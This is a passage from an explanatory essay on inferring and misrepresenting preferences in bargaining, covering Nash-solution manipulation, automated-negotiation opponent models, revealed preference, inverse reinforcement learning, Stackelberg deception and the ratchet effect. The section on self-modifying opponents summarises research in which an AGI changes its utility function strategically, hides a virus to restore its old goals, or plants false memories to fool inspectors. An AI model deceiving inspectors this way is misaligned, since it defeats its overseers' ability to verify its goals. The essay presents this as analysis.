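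Small errors are more dangerous when the two sides must choose among separate deals and can't use lotteries. Suppose deal D is worth 8 to her and 5 to him, and deal E is worth 4 to her and 9.9 to him. The products of their utilities are 40 and 39.6, so the Nash rule picks D. If he declares that E is worth 10.1 to him, its product rises to 40.4 and the rule picks E instead. Exaggerating one number by 2% nearly doubles his utility and halves hers.

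The same lie would achieve very little if they could use lotteries. The solution would be a lottery, and the lie would raise the chance of E from 49% to 51%, lowering her expected utility only from 6.04 to 5.96. If they can't use lotteries, they could choose a rule that depends only on rankings, and she would then need to know only how he ranks the deals. Kıbrıs notes that many such rules exist when the number of deals is finite.

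### Opponents that choose what to value

So far, we have assumed that the opponent has a fixed utility function that he could lie about. An artificial agent might be able to change its own utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would often have a reason to do this.

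In one of their examples, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. One of them changes its utility function so that it would hate to get less than $80. The other will probably agree to give it $80, because otherwise it gets nothing. Like Schelling's house buyer with his bet, the first agent isn't lying, because it really prefers no deal to $79.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent that only wants money may do better by changing its utility function than by pretending to insist on $80, because other agents may respond to the utility function itself. An agent that was only pretending would still prefer $50 to nothing, and an opponent who could see this would offer $50. They conclude that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects to do better by the standards of its old one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly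 observe the change. Changing a utility function therefore becomes more effective as inspection improves, even though lying becomes harder.

Armstrong's theorem applies here too. If a liar can get an outcome by declaring a false utility function, an agent can get the same outcome by really adopting that function and declaring it honestly. Adopting the function has a drawback that lying doesn't, because a liar can declare a different function to each opponent. An agent that really prefers no deal to getting less than $80 will also walk away from an opponent who will never offer more than $50.

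The agent would therefore rather convince others that it had changed its utility function without really changing it. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could make the change but hide a virus that would later restore the old function. An inspector would have to find out whether a change was both real and permanent.

An agent could even adopt a utility function to trick its enemies into helping it. In another of their examples, an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it changes itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces more of the paperclips it originally wanted.

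A bargainer can get a similar advantage by sending an agent who, as Schelling noted, can have different incentives from his own. Suppose the person with the square-root utility function sends an agent whose utility is linear. The agent declares this honestly and gets half of the good, whereas the person himself would have got a third.

If both sides use these tactics, they may do worse than if neither did. Two agents that both insist on $80 get nothing. In a preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which some agents have aggressive utility functions and others passive ones. We can calculate the share of each type for the $100 example. Suppose that agents meet at random, and that passive agents split the money equally with each other but accept $20 from aggressive agents. The two types do equally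 well when 60% of agents are aggressive. Both agents are then aggressive in 36% of meetings, and neither gets anything. Agents get $32 on average, compared with $50 if they were all passive.

### Bargaining with the original

A bargainer could treat an agent that has changed its utility function as if it still had the original one. If someone else created or sent the agent, she could use that person's utility function instead. An agent that expected this would have no reason to change itself, and nobody would gain by sending a tougher delegate.

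This works well against the delegate with the linear utility function. She uses the square-root function of the person who sent him and offers a third of the good. The delegate prefers a third to nothing, so he accepts.

Her policy works less well against the agent that insists on $80. She offers $50, the agent refuses, and both get nothing. By then she would do better to accept $20, so her policy helps only if agents know about it before they change and believe that she will stick to it. A milder policy is to accept the $80 demand with a probability just under 5/8. The agent would then average slightly less than $50, so it would have done better not to change, and she would still average about $12.

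To make her policy believable, she might have to change her own preferences. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could deter blackmail by publicly making itself hate giving in. But they admit blackmail is hard to define, and ask how a demand for $80 differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee without being paid. An opponent with the same policy could accuse her of choosing her preferences strategically.

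She also has to decide how far back to look. The first utility function an agent had isn't necessarily the right one, because its creators may have designed it to be a tough bargainer. The creators' preferences have a history too, and she can't trace it back forever. Her test should depend on why the preferences changed. She could ask whether the change would have been worth making if nobody else could observe it. Changing to insist on $80 fails this test, because it only helps if the other side knows about it.

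The test also helps with honest changes of mind. If a friend becomes a vegetarian, it makes no sense to keep offering him steak because he used to like it. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AGI that wants to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. The AGI would have to change its goal even if nobody was watching.

But some changes that fail the test are harmless. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both change their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They do this to influence each other, but not to exploit anyone. If a third agent then offers the first a choice between ten paperclips and a mixture of six paperclips and six thumbtacks, it will choose the mixture, though it would originally have preferred the ten paperclips.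 Someone who bargained with it based on its original utility function would therefore offer it the wrong deal.

To apply the policy, an inspector would need to know an agent's history, even if they could read its current utility function perfectly. Two agents could have exactly the same code, although one had always hated getting less than $80 and the other had adopted this preference last week to get a better deal. The policy would treat these two agents differently.

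An agent that changes its utility function might leave evidence of the original in its code. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could add a condition forbidding any further change that would be worse by its original standards. An inspector who found this condition could learn those standards. But the condition could also make other agents trust the change less, which gives the agent a reason to leave it out.

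A self-modifying agent's past choices are less useful for finding out what it wants now, because they may reflect values it no longer has. Miller and colleagues think others could still partly predict the changes, since the agent makes them to influence how others treat it. The agent's own account of its past may not help much. In a story that opens their paper, an AGI worries that its earlier self gave it false memories to hide a plan to restore its old goals. Its creators might have better records, but if they built it to bargain for them, they would have a reason to falsify those records.

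## What do an opponent's offers, reactions and past choices reveal?

Most opponents can't rewrite their own utility functions, so their past choices are still evidence of what they want today. A bargainer can also learn from the offers an opponent makes during the talks and from how he responds to hers. But negotiators usually keep their preferences private so that others can't exploit them, as Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) point out in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*.

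Hindriks and Tykhonov work on automated negotiation, in which programs exchange offers on behalf of people or firms. Researchers have built many opponent models, which estimate the other side's utility function and update the estimate as evidence comes in. The models often have little evidence, because a typical negotiation ends after 5 to 30 moves.

### Counting what he asks for

The simplest opponent models count how often each option appears in an opponent's offers. Suppose a shop is buying equipment, and the price and delivery day are still open. In ten offers, the shop's negotiator asks for the low price nine times and accepts the high price once. He asks for Monday four times, Tuesday three times and Wednesday three times. The seller might guess that he cares more about the price than the day, because he rarely changes it, and that he slightly prefers Monday.

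Smith's frequency model, which Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, use and describe, turns these counts into numbers. An issue's weight is the share of offers that contain its most common value, so the price gets 0.9 and the delivery day 0.4. Each value then gets a score, which is its count divided by the count of the most common value. The low price scores 1 and the high price 1/9, while Monday scores 1 and Wednesday 3/4. The estimated utility of a deal is the weighted average of its scores. For the low price with delivery on Wednesday, this is

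$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.75}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

For the high price with delivery on Monday, it is only about 0.38.

Li and colleagues chose this model because it is simple and because frequency models had done well in an earlier comparison. But it needs an opponent who varies his offers. If he repeats the same offer ten times, the model gives every issue a weight of 1, and the seller can't tell which one the opponent cares about.

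The model also assumes that the utility of a deal is a weighted sum over separate issues. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) notes that such assumptions make the computation easier but limit which preferences a model can express. For example, a weighted sum can't represent a buyer who wants delivery on Monday only if the price is low.

The 0.92 and 0.38 also don't measure the buyer's attitude to risk, because they come from how often he asked for things, not from which gambles he would accept.

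### Comparing hypotheses about his preferences

Hindriks and Tykhonov start from a list of utility functions that the opponent might have, and use each offer to update the probability of each one. Each candidate function consists of a ranking of the issues by importance and a simple shape for each issue, such as "the lower the better" or "best at one value and worse on either side". With three issues, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, in order of importance. Five issues with ten possible shapes each give 12 million candidates, so for larger negotiations they update the beliefs about each issue separately.

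To update the probabilities, the model needs to know how likely the opponent would be to make a particular offer if he had a particular utility function. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that he begins by asking for his favourite deal and then concedes a little each round. In round $t$ he aims for a utility of about $1 - 0.05t$. An offer is likely under a hypothesis $h$ if its utility according to $h$ is close to this target:

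$$P(\text{offer} \mid h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(u_h - \text{target})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $u_h$ is the offer's utility under the hypothesis, and the spread $\sigma$ says how far from the target his offers tend to fall.

Suppose the seller thinks it equally likely that the buyer cares mainly about price or mainly about delivery. In round 2, his target is 0.9, and she sets the spread at 0.1. He makes an offer that would be worth 0.85 to him if he cares mainly about price and 0.60 if he cares mainly about delivery. These miss the target by 0.05 and 0.30, so the offer favours the price hypothesis by a ratio of

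$$\exp\left(\frac{0.30^2 - 0.05^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right) = \exp(4.375) \approx 79$$

She should now be almost 99% sure that he cares mainly about price.

This is a lot to conclude from one offer, and it depends heavily on the assumed target. If he is conceding faster than she thinks and is aiming for 0.60, the same offer favours the delivery hypothesis by about 23 to 1. If he is aiming for 0.725, halfway between the two utilities, it favours neither. The ratio also depends on the spread, falling from 79 to about 3 if she sets it at 0.2. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that overconfidence about the opponent's tactics can lead to wrong results. She therefore has to know a good deal about how he bargains before she can learn what he wants from his offers.

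In one of several simulated negotiations used to test the model, a dealer and a buyer had to settle four issues with 810,000 possible combinations. A dealer that used the model got a utility of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for one that considered only its own preferences when conceding. The buyer also did better when the dealer used the model, with a utility of 0.76 instead of 0.56. A third dealer, which used public knowledge about the issues but didn't learn the buyer's priorities, got 0.78.

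These results show that a rough opponent model can lead to better deals for both sides, but not that the model recovered the buyer's utility function accurately. Hindriks and Tykhonov left that question for future work. The buyer used a standard strategy in every test and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

### Working out how he bargains

Li and colleagues tried to identify the opponent's strategy directly. They had an agent negotiate repeatedly against ten known strategies, and trained neural networks to recognise which one an opponent was using from the sequence of offers. The method only works for opponents who use one of the known strategies. It is also circular, because the agent has to know what an offer is worth to the opponent to tell whether it is a concession. When the agent didn't know this, it used estimates from the frequency model.

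ChargingBoul, a program that competed in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, uses a much simpler method. Shymanski (2025) explains in *ChargingBoul* that the program estimates preferences by counting, then looks at when the opponent started to make new offers. It splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it adds one to a score and splits that half again. A score of 5 or more suggests an opponent who hardly moved until just before the deadline. In the next negotiation, ChargingBoul holds out about as long as that opponent did. If the score is below 5, it checks in a similar way whether the offers improved over time and classifies the opponent as stubborn or conceding.

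ChargingBoul came second in the competition with an average utility of 0.724, only 0.001 behind the winner. It came first in an unofficial rerun, and again when the organisers removed all the agents' learning mechanisms. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how much it gained by classifying opponents. It came tenth in a later test by another team against a different set of agents.

### Adding what he says

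*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's model to use what negotiators say as well as what they offer. A language model extracts statements such as "this issue is important to us" from each message. The method assumes that a party is more likely to call an issue important if it gives that issue more weight. If price has a weight of 1/2 under one hypothesis and 1/6 under another, a message that calls price important favours the first by 3 to 1. The method multiplies this ratio by the corresponding ratio from the party's offer.

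In one experiment, six parties had up to 24 rounds to agree on five issues about building a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. All the parties were agents based on the language model GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran 500 trials of each method. When every agent modelled the others using both offers and dialogue, all six agreed in 62% of trials, compared with 56% when they used offers alone. Agents without an explicit opponent model reached full agreement in 37% of trials. When the language model was asked to guess the other parties' scores directly, the rate was only 32%.

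The dialogue also made the estimates more accurate on average, reducing the mean squared error from 189 with offers alone to 159. For one party, the mayor, the error rose from 112 to 159. The share of trials in which at least five parties agreed, including the two with a veto, fell slightly, from 92% to 89%.

Konishi and colleagues assume that what the parties say is broadly true, which a liar could exploit. If he calls the price important in three separate messages, he shifts the odds in favor of that claim by a factor of 27 without conceding anything. They suggest giving a party's statements less weight when its offers don't fit them. This would catch a careless liar, but a liar whose offers matched his false statements would look reliable.

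Their method also doesn't estimate how well each party would do without a deal (the disagreement point), which they leave for later work. This is a serious gap because an opponent can gain a lot from a small lie about it.

### Watching how he reacts

A bargainer could question the opponent and try to tell from his manner whether he is lying, but people aren't good at this. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bargainer who starts at even odds and has 54% accuracy on both lies and truths should move only to 54 to 46 after forming an impression. Even with a perfect lie detector, the seller would learn only that the buyer's "60" was false. She would have to ask more questions to find out that the real figure was 100.

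A seller can learn more from a price the buyer accepts than from one he refuses. A buyer who pays 70 has shown that the good is worth at least 70 to him, unless he made a mistake or expects some other benefit from the deal. If he turns down 70, the good may be worth less than that to him, or he may be hoping for a lower price. Vente and colleagues describe opponent models that estimate the probability that an opponent will accept each possible proposal. These estimates can help a seller choose her next offer, but they only predict whether the buyer will accept a price now, and he may refuse a price even when the good is worth more than that to him.

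The seller could make refusals more informative by making a final offer. If the buyer believes that it is final and that refusing won't get him a better price later, he should refuse only if the good is worth less to him than the price. But the seller risks losing a profitable sale. Suppose the good is worth 40 to her, and she thinks its value to him is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. A final offer of 70 has a 50% chance of ending the talks, and most buyers who refuse it would have paid more than 40. If he accepts, she learns only that his value is between 70 and 100.

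### What his purchases show

Past choices can be better evidence, particularly if the opponent made them before he had any reason to mislead the other side. Economists use the term "revealed preference", which they associate with Paul Samuelson, for the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. It starts from the observation that someone who buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another presumably doesn't prefer the other one.

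Suppose a man went shopping for bread and wine three times, and the prices were different each time:

| Trip | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | What he bought | What he spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 loaves, 2 bottles | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 loaves, 4 bottles | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 loaves, 1 bottle | 6 |

On the first trip, he could have bought the second basket for 7, so he prefers the first basket to the second. On the second trip, he could have bought the third basket for 9, so he prefers the second to the third. On the third trip, the other two baskets were too expensive. His choices are therefore consistent, and he ranks the baskets in the order he bought them.

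Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an increasing, concave utility function can explain a buyer's purchases as the best he could afford, unless his choices form a loop. In such a loop, he chose each basket when he could have afforded the next, and the last when he could have afforded the first, with at least one rejected basket costing less than he spent.

The choices would have been inconsistent if a loaf had cost 4 and a bottle 1 on the third trip. He would then have spent 17 on the third basket when he could have bought the second for 16. Since he had already chosen the second over the third, no utility function in which more is better could explain both choices.

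Someone bargaining with this man can check his claims against his shopping. Suppose he says he values a loaf and a bottle equally, the same lie both people told in the earlier example about trading bread for wine. On his second trip, he bought only seven items, though the same money would have bought ten bottles. If he had valued loaves and bottles equally, he would have bought the ten bottles.

But these purchases reveal only how he ranks the baskets. The concavity of Afriat's function doesn't show that he dislikes risk, because functions that aren't concave can rank the baskets in the same way. To learn about his attitude to risk, she needs to see him choose between gambles.

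Suppose an opponent once had a 50% chance of winning a disputed sum in a lawsuit and would otherwise get nothing. He refused to settle for 20% of the sum and later accepted 30%. If his utility from a share $x$ is $x^a$, refusing 20% means that $0.2^a$ is at most 0.5, and accepting 30% means that $0.3^a$ is at least 0.5, so $a$ must be between about 0.43 and 0.58. If he now divides a similar sum with someone whose utility is linear, the Nash solution would give him between 30% and 37%. He would get half if he could pass off his own utility as linear, but these two past choices would be enough to show that it isn't.

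The calculation assumes he agreed that his chance of winning was 50%. If he privately thought it was only 25%, he would have refused 20% and accepted 30% even with a linear utility function. The settlement alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

### When he may not be choosing well

Revealed preference assumes that people choose what they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour, usually makes a similar assumption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and estimates the reward function, which plays the role of the utility function. Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent is more likely to choose more valuable actions.

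People also make systematic mistakes, and it is hard to infer what someone wants without knowing which mistakes he makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only a person's policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which turns the reward function into the policy and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

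Take a buyer who accepts any price below 60 and refuses any price above it. His behaviour has at least three explanations:

- The good is worth 60 to him, and he chooses whatever is best for him.
- He has exactly the opposite preferences, so he wants to pay more than 60 and hates to pay less, but he always chooses whatever is worst for him.
- He has no preferences at all and follows a fixed habit.

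All three predict the same behaviour at every price, so the seller can't tell them apart by watching him longer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this is worse than the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. An unknown scale or zero point doesn't matter, and if several reward functions fit a rational agent's behaviour in one environment, an observer can narrow them down by watching the agent in others.

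Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning the sensible explanation into the reversed one takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the program becomes barely longer. The habit explanation is also simple, because its program only has to describe the policy, and any explanation of the behaviour already contains enough information to produce the policy.

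Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the true explanation of human behaviour is probably much more complex than the habit. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems to be weaker for wine. This part of their argument is less convincing, because the true explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, just as the laws of physics might be the shortest way to describe everything that happens.

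But the problem of the reversed preferences doesn't depend on that conjecture. A seller who only wanted to predict which prices the buyer would accept could ignore the difference between the true and reversed explanations, because both give the same predictions. If she wants to put his true utility function into a bargaining rule, though, the reversed explanation would make the rule pick deals that he hates.

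The result also lets a liar explain away his past choices. A buyer who has often paid 90 for similar goods could now say that they are worth only 60 to him and that his earlier purchases were mistakes. No record of his behaviour can prove him wrong unless the two sides have agreed on what counts as a mistake. They would do better to agree on this before anyone looks at the record.

### How much a few assumptions restore

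In practice, people judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

Even weak assumptions can rule out a lot. Suppose a buyer accepts a price of 80 about 88% of the time and a price of 120 about 12% of the time. The seller assumes that he chooses because of his preferences, and that he is more likely to choose an option the better it is for him. This rules out the habit and the reversed preferences. She then assumes a standard formula for his mistakes:

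$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - p)/s}}$$

Here $v$ is what the good is worth to him, $p$ is the price and $s$ measures how erratic he is. From the two acceptance rates, she calculates his true value, $v = 100$, and $s = 10$.

This buyer's mistakes make his value easier to infer. A consistent buyer would always accept 80 and always refuse 120, which would show only that his value was somewhere in between. More generally, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about what he wants than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of his irrationality. But if the observer treated systematic biases as random mistakes, her inferences became much worse, and in some cases she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her initial guess.

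*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how economists and computer scientists infer an agent's rewards when its choices alone don't determine them. If there are $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ possible actions in each, there are $|S||A|$ unknown rewards. But an observer can learn only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers from how often the agent takes each action, because the probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. If she assumes a value for the reward of one action in every situation, $|S|(|A|-1)$ unknown rewards remain, and she can calculate them provided she also knows the agent's beliefs and how much it cares about the future.

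In the example of the buyer, the fixed reward is the value of zero assigned to refusing. Choosing a zero point once is harmless, but the seller also has to assume that refusing is equally good for him every time. If he sometimes had another seller to go to, she would mistake a good alternative for a low valuation of her product. She could avoid this by finding out about his alternatives separately, or by running experiments that change one thing at a time.

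### What his past deals show

A bargainer might also have records of how the opponent divided things with other people. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) asked what an observer can learn from such records if she knows the two sides used the Nash solution but doesn't know their utility functions or disagreement points.

Without further assumptions, an observer who sees only the final division learns nothing about the bargainers' preferences. Suppose two people divided 100, with the first getting 60 and the second 40. Perhaps both have linear utilities and the first had another offer worth 20. Perhaps neither had another offer and the second was more risk-averse. Or perhaps the first would have refused anything below 60 and the second anything below 40, so only one division was acceptable to both. This last explanation works for any utility functions and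 any division that leaves nothing over.

Chiappori and colleagues then assume that the value of having no deal doesn't depend on how much there is to divide, and that some fact about each side, such as age or education, affects only that side's utilities. Under these assumptions, an observer can test whether the two sides are using the Nash solution. For example, both sides must get more when there is more to divide. But many different utility functions still fit the same divisions. The egalitarian rule could also have produced them with different utility functions, so the observer needs to know which rule the two sides used.

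The observer can learn much more if she knows one side's utility function and disagreement point. Chiappori and colleagues show that she can then calculate the other side's gain from any deal, up to its scale. A bargainer who looks back at her own deals is in this position, because she knows her own preferences. Suppose her utility is linear, she gets nothing without a deal, and the opponent has always received a third of whatever there was to divide. When his share is $x$, hers is $2x$, so the equal-risk condition for the Nash solution becomes

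$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = \frac{1}{2x}$$

where $u$ measures his gain over no deal. The solution is $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, up to scale. She has found his attitude to risk without seeing him gamble.

A negotiator may also be able to learn about both sides of other people's deals. This works if something affects how well each side would do without a deal but not how much it likes what it gets from one. The payment each side receives if the talks fail might be an example. Chiappori and colleagues show that how the division changes with these payments reveals both utility functions and both disagreement points, up to scale and zero point. They extend the result to cases in which the observer can't see everything that affects the deal, as long as the hidden factors are unrelated to the payments.

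A negotiator learns very little from failed talks alone. But if she can find the smallest amount that she and her opponent can agree to divide, it is the sum of the minimum that each would accept. For example, if they agree whenever there is more than 30 to divide, and she would accept anything above 20, then his minimum is 10. This would be useful because it is hard to check an opponent's claims about his alternatives. But if he has been exaggerating his minimum, some talks will have failed when both could have gained, and she will overestimate his minimum.

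Past deals have the same problem, because she can use them to calculate only the utility function the opponent declared, which may not be his true one. If he always declared a linear utility function, which is the best declaration when dividing a single good, he would have got half each time, and she would conclude that his utility was linear. A long record of equal splits is therefore consistent with any concave utility function. His lawsuit and his shopping are better evidence, as long as he didn't expect her to look at them.

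## Can an opponent falsify the record from which it is judged?

An opponent who knows that someone will study his choices can choose so as to mislead them. The buyer in the opening sale could refuse a price of 80 today, though the good is worth 100 to him, so that the seller asks for less tomorrow. Game theorists study this kind of lie in leader–follower games, also called Stackelberg games, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it before choosing a reply. A seller who posts a take-it-or-leave-it price is a leader, and the buyer who accepts or refuses it is a follower.

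The leader's best strategy depends on how the follower will reply, which depends on his utility function. If she doesn't know it, she can infer it by trying different strategies and watching his replies. Researchers have designed several methods for this, but most assume that he always gives the reply that is truly best for him.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower who replies as if he had a different utility function can steer the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself however he replies. He can also calculate the best such lie in polynomial time, so the calculation stays manageable even in large games.

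### An example with two choices each

In one of their examples, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives her utility and then his:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

She can also commit to choosing Top with some probability $x$. Left is then worth $1-x$ to him, and Right is always worth 0.1, so he chooses Left as long as $x$ is at most 0.9. Her best strategy is $x = 0.9$, which gives her 0.9 and him 0.1. This makes him indifferent between Left and Right, but theorists usually assume that he breaks such ties in her favour, because she could make him strictly prefer Left by lowering $x$ slightly.

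Now suppose he behaves as if Right were worth 1 to him. He then chooses Right unless she is certain to choose Bottom. She gets 0 whatever she does, and if she settles on Bottom, he chooses Left and his true payoff is 1.

This lie relies on luck, because every strategy gives her 0 and she has no particular reason to choose Bottom. If she chooses Top, he has to answer Right and gets only 0.1. He would do better to behave as if Right were worth 0.99. He then chooses Left whenever $x$ is at most 0.01, so $x = 0.01$ becomes her only best strategy. She gets 0.01 and he gets 0.99.

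Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can avoid ties like this while giving up arbitrarily little utility, as long as the leader has only one best basic choice against each of his replies. The example doesn't meet that condition, because Top and Bottom both give her 0 when he chooses Right, but the adjustment still works here.

### Why the lie works

Suppose the follower wants the leader to commit to a particular strategy, to which he will give a particular reply. He can threaten to answer every other strategy in the way that is worst for her. Those strategies then give her at most her maximin value, so she has no reason to prefer them if the outcome he wants gives her at least that much. If it gives her less, she can do better by switching to the strategy that guarantees her maximin value, whatever he threatens.

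A threat this crude might expose the follower's deception. If Right is a best reply to two strategies, it must also be a best reply to any mixture of them. No utility function could therefore explain the behaviour of a follower who answers Right to everything except one strategy in the middle.

Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always reach the same outcome with behaviour that a utility function does explain. Roughly, he acts as if he wanted the opposite of what the leader wants, except that he likes one reply as long as it gives her no more than she would get from the outcome he is aiming for. In the example, he chooses Left only if $x$ is at most 0.01. His replies are consistent, so the leader can't catch him by looking for contradictions, as someone could with the man who bought bread and wine.

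To find his best lie, the follower considers each of his possible replies. For each one, he solves a linear program, which computers can do quickly, to find the leader's strategy that maximizes his true utility while giving her at least her maximin value. He then picks the best result.

The result resembles Armstrong's theorem, but the victim's minimum is different. Under the Nash solution, it is the disagreement point. A leader can't always walk away, so her minimum is what she can secure against a follower who is trying to hurt her, which may be worse than no deal. Armstrong's liar also had to declare a false utility function, but this follower declares nothing, so a bargainer who judges her opponent only by his actions is still exposed to the same kind of lie.

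Both kinds of liar need to know what the other side wants, but the follower can find this out. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) study a follower who starts with no information about the leader's utilities. He tries out invented utility functions and observes which strategy she commits to. For example, if he acts as if Left were always best for him, her choice shows her best response to Left. The number of experiments he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Hiding her utilities, another of Armstrong's defences, therefore doesn't protect her for long from an opponent who can experiment on her. However, the method requires her to treat each experiment as a new follower with new preferences.

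### What it costs to keep up a lie

A follower loses nothing by declaring a false utility function, but to falsify the record he has to make real choices that fit the lie. He loses something whenever such a choice isn't the best one for him. Birmpas and colleagues count only the final outcome and ignore what he loses while the leader is learning.

In their example, she might test him by choosing Top half of the time. Left would then give him 0.5, but to keep up the lie he has to choose Right and get 0.1. He would lose 4 over ten such tests. Once she settles on $x = 0.01$, he loses nothing more by lying, because Left fits the lie and is also what he really prefers. He gains 0.89 per round compared with honesty, so he recovers his losses after five rounds.

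*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures how a leader's losses depend on how much the follower fakes. The leader repeatedly sets an incentive and learns the follower's type from his responses. If he always gives the reply that is best for him at the moment, her total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with knowing his type from the start, grows only as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A follower who thinks ahead may prefer to mislead her in a way that stops her average loss from shrinking.

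Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, used the same game but limited how much the follower could fake. Each departure from his best immediate reply costs him an amount proportional to its square, and his total expected cost can't exceed a budget $C_T$. They show that, in the worst case, the leader's total loss is of the order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}$$

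The $\log T$ term comes from learning from noisy observations, and she incurs it even if he is honest. Beyond that, her loss grows in proportion to his budget for faking, until she loses a constant amount in every round. No way of learning from his actions does better, and a simple average of past observations does as well, even if she doesn't know his budget.

A cleverer learning method can't protect the leader from deception, because a follower of one type can imitate another. If she can reliably identify the second type from its behaviour, she will just as reliably mistake the imitator for it.

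The follower's loss grows with the square of his departure, so halving the departure cuts the loss to a quarter but still shifts her estimate half as far. Some faking is therefore likely to benefit him as long as there are later rounds to influence. In a worked example, the follower fakes by the same amount in every round except the last, when he has no reason to fake.

Faking can even help the leader slightly. In that example, her learning rule estimates the follower's type at about 0.46 on average, when it is actually 1 and he wants her to think it is 3. A small budget lets him raise her estimate to 0.476, which is closer to the truth, and her average loss per round falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a larger budget, her loss rises to 0.1546. The small budget helps her only because her learning rule was already biased.

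### The ratchet effect

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. The name comes from planned economies, in which a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, so its managers held back output. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985, and in 1988 Oliver Hart and Tirole studied a seller who deals with the same buyer repeatedly.

A two-period example shows how it works. The seller has one unit to sell in each period, and each is worth 40 to her. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a unit is worth 100 to the buyer and a 75% chance that it is worth 60. She names a price in each period and can't commit to the second price in advance.

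If the buyer is short-sighted, he accepts any price up to his true value. The seller should start by asking for 100. If he accepts, she asks for 100 again and makes a total profit of 120. If he refuses, she asks for 60 in the second period and makes 20. Her average profit is 45, compared with 40 if she asks for 60 both times.

A buyer who thinks ahead ruins the test. Suppose his value is 100. If he accepts a price above 60, she learns his value and asks for 100 next time, which leaves him with no gain. If he refuses, she asks for 60 next time and he gains 40. Let $\delta$ be the weight he gives to next period's gains. He accepts a first price of $p$ only if

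$$100 - p \ge 40\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the highest first price the buyer accepts is 64. The seller could ask for 64 and find out his value, but her average profit would be only 36. She earns more, 40, by asking for 60 both times, but then she learns nothing about his value. Because the seller knows that the buyer would refuse a good price, he never has to do it.

Whether faking pays depends on his patience. If the first price is 80, refusing costs him 20 and gains him $40\delta$, so it pays if $\delta$ is above a half. Patience matters more in a long relationship, because one lie can keep the price low many times. If they trade forever, the later periods have a total weight of $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\delta$ is above a half. The lie is then worth more than 40 to him, so he refuses every price above 60. She can't learn which kind of buyer he is from a price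 of 60 or less either, because both kinds accept it. Hart and Tirole similarly found that in a long relationship the seller learns almost nothing until near the end.

### Reacting slowly

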